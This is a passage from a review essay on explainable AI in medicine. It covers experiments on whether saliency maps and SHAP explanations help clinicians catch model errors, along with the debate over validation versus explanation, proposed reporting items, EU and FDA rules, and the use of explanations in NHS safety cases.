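| Followed it when diagnosis and reasons were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed it when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed it when only the reasons were right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed it when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice as often as the short answer. The step-by-step advice was also right about one more patient out of 20, and that patient alone could account for several of the 7.2 points.

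Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three versions were right or all three were wrong, its advantage over the short answer was no longer significant (94.0% against 89.6%). The experiment is better evidence that a list of five diagnoses is risky, since radiologists followed the first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong, although this comparison included only seven patients.

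*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the layout of an AI's explanations but not their content. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with a conversational AI whose explanations appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Trust was highest with highlighted text, and flowcharts took the longest to use, but the layout had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was already 97.5% with a more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so no layout had much room to improve it.

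### Why explanations rarely expose an error

One reason is that people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-medical experiment in which good and poor explanations alike made people follow a model more. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasons were wrong. Perhaps they didn't check the reasons, or already knew the diagnosis.

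Scrambling the explanations is a direct way to test whether clinicians read them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, so that they were attached to the wrong ones, and showed the result to clinicians without telling them it had been altered. If clinicians accept the same doses with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't what persuades them.

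A clinician who studies a heat map may still not notice that the diagnosis is wrong. A photograph of a mole contains one obvious object, and the maps for "melanoma" and "ordinary mole" may both highlight it. The map then looks sensible whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, as with the brain tumour maps that Jin and colleagues tested. Even a perfectly faithful map would not help, because a model can use the right part of the image and still give the wrong diagnosis.

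Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues tested it by showing half the participants the model's advice before they gave any answer. Among doctors who saw written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. But the order made no significant difference to participants' final accuracy, so Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they claim clear evidence for letting clinicians answer first. Letting them do so is still a sensible precaution, because a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can at least notice that the model disagrees.

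Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, because checking an explanation takes effort that a busy doctor may prefer to spend on the patient. None of these experiments varied the time available, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the intensive-care experiment, doctors took 79 seconds per patient when they saw only the model's dose and 83 seconds when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Either they read the explanation very quickly or many of them skipped it.

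Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly rejected wrong AI advice on a skin problem. They also cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped doctors who were not radiologists read chest radiographs more accurately. This fits the skin experiments, in which people less skilled at the task gained more from an explanation when the advice was good.

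A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice from a model isn't always showing automation bias. If a photograph doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, it is reasonable to follow a model that is right 80% of the time, even though this will sometimes lead to an error.

### Small samples and simulated patients

In most of these studies, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that explanations have no effect, especially when the model was wrong. If doctors accepted 40% of a model's errors without an explanation and 50% with one, a study would need about 385 decisions on wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the experiment with primary care physicians, about 38 doctors saw each display and each judged two or three wrong outputs, or about 96 such decisions per display. The experiment could therefore have missed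 a substantial harm or benefit from Grad-CAM.

Simulated cases also lack much of the information doctors use to catch errors. The primary care physicians couldn't examine the skin, ask how long the rash had been there or arrange a biopsy. With a real patient, they might reject more of the wrong advice.

These experiments could also underestimate how often doctors accept a model's errors in practice. Researchers include many errors so that they have enough to study, and in several experiments the model was wrong about 17% to 25% of the time. A doctor whose tool has been right for weeks may stop checking it, and one session with 12 photographs can't show that. Doctors may also be more careful than usual when they know that researchers are recording their answers.

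A trial in a working hospital could address these problems by randomly switching the explanations on or off, but it would have to be large. If the model is wrong for 5% of patients, each group needs 7,700 patients to collect 385 wrong outputs, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient.

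## What to show clinicians and what to claim for it

Most hospitals will have to choose a display before anyone runs a trial that large. The choice depends on what should justify a clinician's trust in a model, and researchers disagree about that.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarize the reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. They also say that Ghassemi and colleagues accept that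 explanations can be useful for studying a model in general.

The strongest argument for explanations is that they expose shortcuts. Validation at a second hospital can show that a model's accuracy drops, but not why. For the COVID-19 networks, saliency maps suggested a cause for the researchers to test. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. That would save money, provided the developers first check that the fault is in the model, not the explanation.

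Cinà and colleagues also defend explanations for individual patients when the model uses patient records, because an input such as "glucose" has a clear meaning, whereas a highlighted kidney on a saliency map doesn't show whether the model recognized a kidney. A named input gives a doctor something to check. If SHAP attributes most of a patient's predicted risk to a lactate of 40, the doctor may notice that someone mistyped 4.0. But she still can't tell whether a correct lactate deserves that much weight, because its SHAP value depends on the baseline and on how the method splits credit between related inputs.

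A more basic objection is that an explanation computed after the fact only approximates the model. Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original model. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that approximations are useful in science, and that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either. Rudin's argument is also limited because an explanation can be accurate without being complete. The statement "Covering this region lowers the score by 0.12" can be exactly true of a model even though it leaves out nearly everything about it.

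Hatherley and colleagues offer thinner practical evidence. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps helped radiologists identify lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than with the model's output alone, and made them more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That is encouraging, but in most other experiments with clinicians, explanations gave little protection against a model's errors. Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations help users predict how the output would respond to a changed input. SHAP and integrated gradients can't show this reliably. A screen that lets a doctor change a value and rerun the model would do it better.

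Other replies appeal to the right to contest an output. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, people considered explanations crucial, particularly when the model and the clinician disagreed. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends in such cases checking the inputs, the evidence, any missing features and the intended use, then seeking a second opinion if the stakes justify it. A SHAP plot can help a doctor decide which inputs to check first, but it helps little with the other steps.

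Accountability provides only limited support for using heat maps. Hatherley and colleagues say that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside "institutional explanations" of who built the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Most of the justification comes from these institutional explanations and the system's record of reliability. A heat map may show why a score was high, but not that it was reasonable to act on the score. Someone investigating a mistake would learn more from a log of the inputs, the model's version, its output, what the clinician saw and what she decided.

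Ghassemi and colleagues make a strong case against using explanations to check a single prediction, but their argument doesn't apply to using them to find faults in a model. The replies are strongest on this second use, and they also address some of what regulators and patients need. Neither side shows that explanations can teach doctors what causes disease. Cinà and colleagues say that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model does.

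Developers can avoid part of the dispute by using a model that is interpretable by design, which Grote lists in *The Allure of Simplicity* as an alternative to both explanation and proven reliability. A short scoring system or a small decision tree needs no separate explanation whose faithfulness could be questioned. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. In the thyroid study, logistic regression did about as well as the tree-based models. When the inputs are a table of clinical variables, developers should try a readable model first. Such models are harder to build for images.

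### What each audience needs

Developers and auditors need saliency maps, importance scores, SHAP values and the tests of all three, because they can follow up a suspicious result with an experiment. A hospital committee needs the conclusions of that work: the model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, the groups in which it fails, the shortcuts the developers found it using, and the tests the explanations failed.

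A doctor at the bedside can use much less. An invented sepsis display might read:

> Risk of sepsis: 30%. At this hospital, 27 of every 100 patients with similar scores developed sepsis. The model often misses sepsis in patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system. This patient's lactate result is nine hours old.

She can act on every line, for instance by repeating the lactate test. None of the lines comes from an explanation method.

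The display could also warn her when a case may be unlike those the model was trained on. This can be estimated by training several networks separately and comparing their predictions. For example, five networks might give one patient probabilities of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and another 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95. Both sets average 0.80, but the wider spread for the second patient is a reason to look more closely at that case. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* suggests sending cases with high uncertainty to an expert, and cautions that the uncertainty estimates may themselves be unreliable in a new setting. If all five networks learned the same shortcut, they could give similar but wrong predictions.

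A hospital should add a SHAP plot or heat map to this screen only if a comparison involving similar clinicians has shown that it improves their decisions. Until then, the explanation could be available through a button for doctors who disagree with the model and want to investigate. This arrangement is a reasonable guess that also needs testing.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* summarizes a proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients need four kinds of information to contest a decision made with AI: how the system used their personal data, the risk of bias, how well the system performs, and how much it contributed to the decision. A hospital can explain all four without a saliency map.

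### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Some researchers suggest that clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's. Zewe reports that the team that ran the skin experiments suggested a version in which the model then offers other conditions to consider. The evidence for this approach is limited, because answering first had no significant effect on final accuracy in those experiments.

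A better argument for the practice is that it lets the hospital measure how much doctors rely on the model. Once the true diagnosis is known, the hospital can compare the doctor's first answer, the model's output and the doctor's final answer to see how often doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, and how often the model helped them correct a mistake. Without the first answer, the hospital can't tell whether a doctor followed the model or already agreed with it.

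The practice takes time, and busy doctors may type anything to get past the screen. It also doesn't suit an alarm meant to call a doctor to a patient nobody has assessed. A hospital could start with a sample of cases in which the doctor has time to think, such as scheduled scan readings.

### Claims and the evidence they need

People often use one explanation to support several claims that need quite different evidence.

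| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The model used this region" | Altering the region changes this patient's score more than altering a similar region elsewhere | A heat map that looks sensible |
| "This variable matters in our population" | Permutation importance on the hospital's own patients, with related variables grouped and an interval | A ranking from the developer's patients |
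| "This prediction is right" | A test, biopsy or follow-up that settles the diagnosis | Any explanation, however faithful |
| "Changing this variable will help the patient" | A trial, or another study designed to measure the effect of the change | A large SHAP value, or a lower score after editing the input |
| "Clinicians decide better with this display" | A comparison with the same predictions shown without it, scored separately for right and wrong predictions | Higher trust or more acceptance |

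The first claim, that the model used the region, is easier to support than to refute, because a model that used it may also have equivalent evidence elsewhere, as with the two shrunken hippocampi. The second claim is about the model's performance, and a variable can be important to that performance in a hospital's population without playing a part in the disease.

For the third claim, a doctor needs to know how often such predictions are right, because she usually has to act before the diagnosis is settled. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of people without cancer, and 5% of the people screened have it. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 45 with cancer and 95 without, so only 32% of its positive results are correct. A heat map centred on a nodule doesn't justify a higher figure unless someone has shown that predictions with such maps are correct more often.

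The last claim has the least support in many specialties. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found that none of the studies using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had comprehensively validated the explanations with clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise reports that prospective evidence of better diagnosis or treatment is scarce. Researchers who run such studies can say that they described a model's behaviour, but not that their explanations make it clinically trustworthy.

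### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Elangovan and Ting want submissions to regulators to name the attribution method. For a clinical model, a usable report would state:

- the versions of the model, the explanation method and the software
- the output explained, including the class and whether the numbers are probabilities, log-odds or raw scores
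- the baseline, and what replaces a missing input or a covered region
- for a saliency map, the layer, colour scale and threshold
- which patients supplied the data, whether the model had trained on them, and how the analyst handled missing values
- the number of repeats and how much the results varied
- any disagreement with a second method, and its cause if known
- every test of the explanation, including the ones it failed

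The last item matters because a developer who runs ten tests and reports only the six passes misleads readers. Formal testing has been rare, at least in older work. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of radiology studies published between 2016 and January 2021, in which 179 studies used explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

For the invented pneumothorax network, whose Grad-CAM maps failed three tests, the report could be this short:

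> We made these maps for version 2.1 of the network with version 1.4 of our Grad-CAM script, which keeps negative gradients. They explain the raw pneumothorax score at the last convolutional layer, on a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM needs no baseline. Every map uses the same colour scale and shows cells above 15% of its maximum. We tested the maps on 800 of our own radiographs from 2025. The network had not trained on any of them, and none had missing data. Repeating Grad-CAM gives an identical map, but maps from five retrained networks had an average IoU of only 0.45, below our minimum of 0.60. On 96 radiographs, occlusion highlighted a different area, and we don't know why. The maps passed our tests with random weights, shuffled labels, a planted 5 cm square and faint noise, but they usually missed a planted 1 cm square. They passed the deletion test at our hospital but failed it at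 a second hospital. They are suitable only for looking for large artefacts in our own radiographs.

### What regulators require

As of October 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's transparency principles demand saliency maps, SHAP or any other particular explanation method.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough to interpret, and Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe any.

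Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, not AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, so some patients may gain this right.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance harder than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices. The delay also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk,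 so Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit duties where product law already gives equal protection, so the requirements for medical devices could still change.

In June 2024, the US FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles, which *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes as non-binding. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations, data and monitoring and, where appropriate, information about the model. Adding explanations doesn't exempt image-reading software from FDA oversight. Elangovan and Ting write that 2025 FDA guidance requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk, though FDA guidance is generally not binding. They acknowledge that the guidance includes no way to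 resolve disagreements between methods.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against a stricter rule because it would currently require explanations computed after the fact for black-box models. Cinà and colleagues suggest letting developers choose a method but requiring them to justify it. That seems the better policy, particularly if the justification must include test results.

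### Explanations in an NHS safety case

Explanations can also serve as evidence in safety documents that hospitals already keep. England's NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. They require a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and how to control it, and a safety case, which argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to these documents at five points:

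| Stage | Explanation evidence |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | SHAP summaries and importance rankings that reveal what the model depends on |
| Verifying the design | SHAP or LIME for individual cases, with checks that alter the inputs |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Release | A summary that links these findings to the remaining risks |
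| Monitoring after release | Checks for changes in the explanations over time |

For a pneumothorax model, the developers could record in the hazard log that the model may miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain. As evidence, they would cite saliency maps that highlight drains and the fall in accuracy when they paint the drains out. To control the hazard, they could retrain the model and then report its accuracy on patients without drains in the safety case.

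Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the proposal is not NHS policy. Its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so it doesn't show that the extra evidence makes patients safer. The design stage accepts SHAP or LIME explanations as evidence if they match clinical expectations. A match shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it reflects how the model works, so the safety case would also need tests of faithfulness.

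Average SHAP values used to monitor a model can change when a hospital starts admitting older patients, even if the model stays the same. Rerunning the model on a stored set of patients, with the SHAP baseline fixed, would show whether the change came from a software update or from the new admissions.
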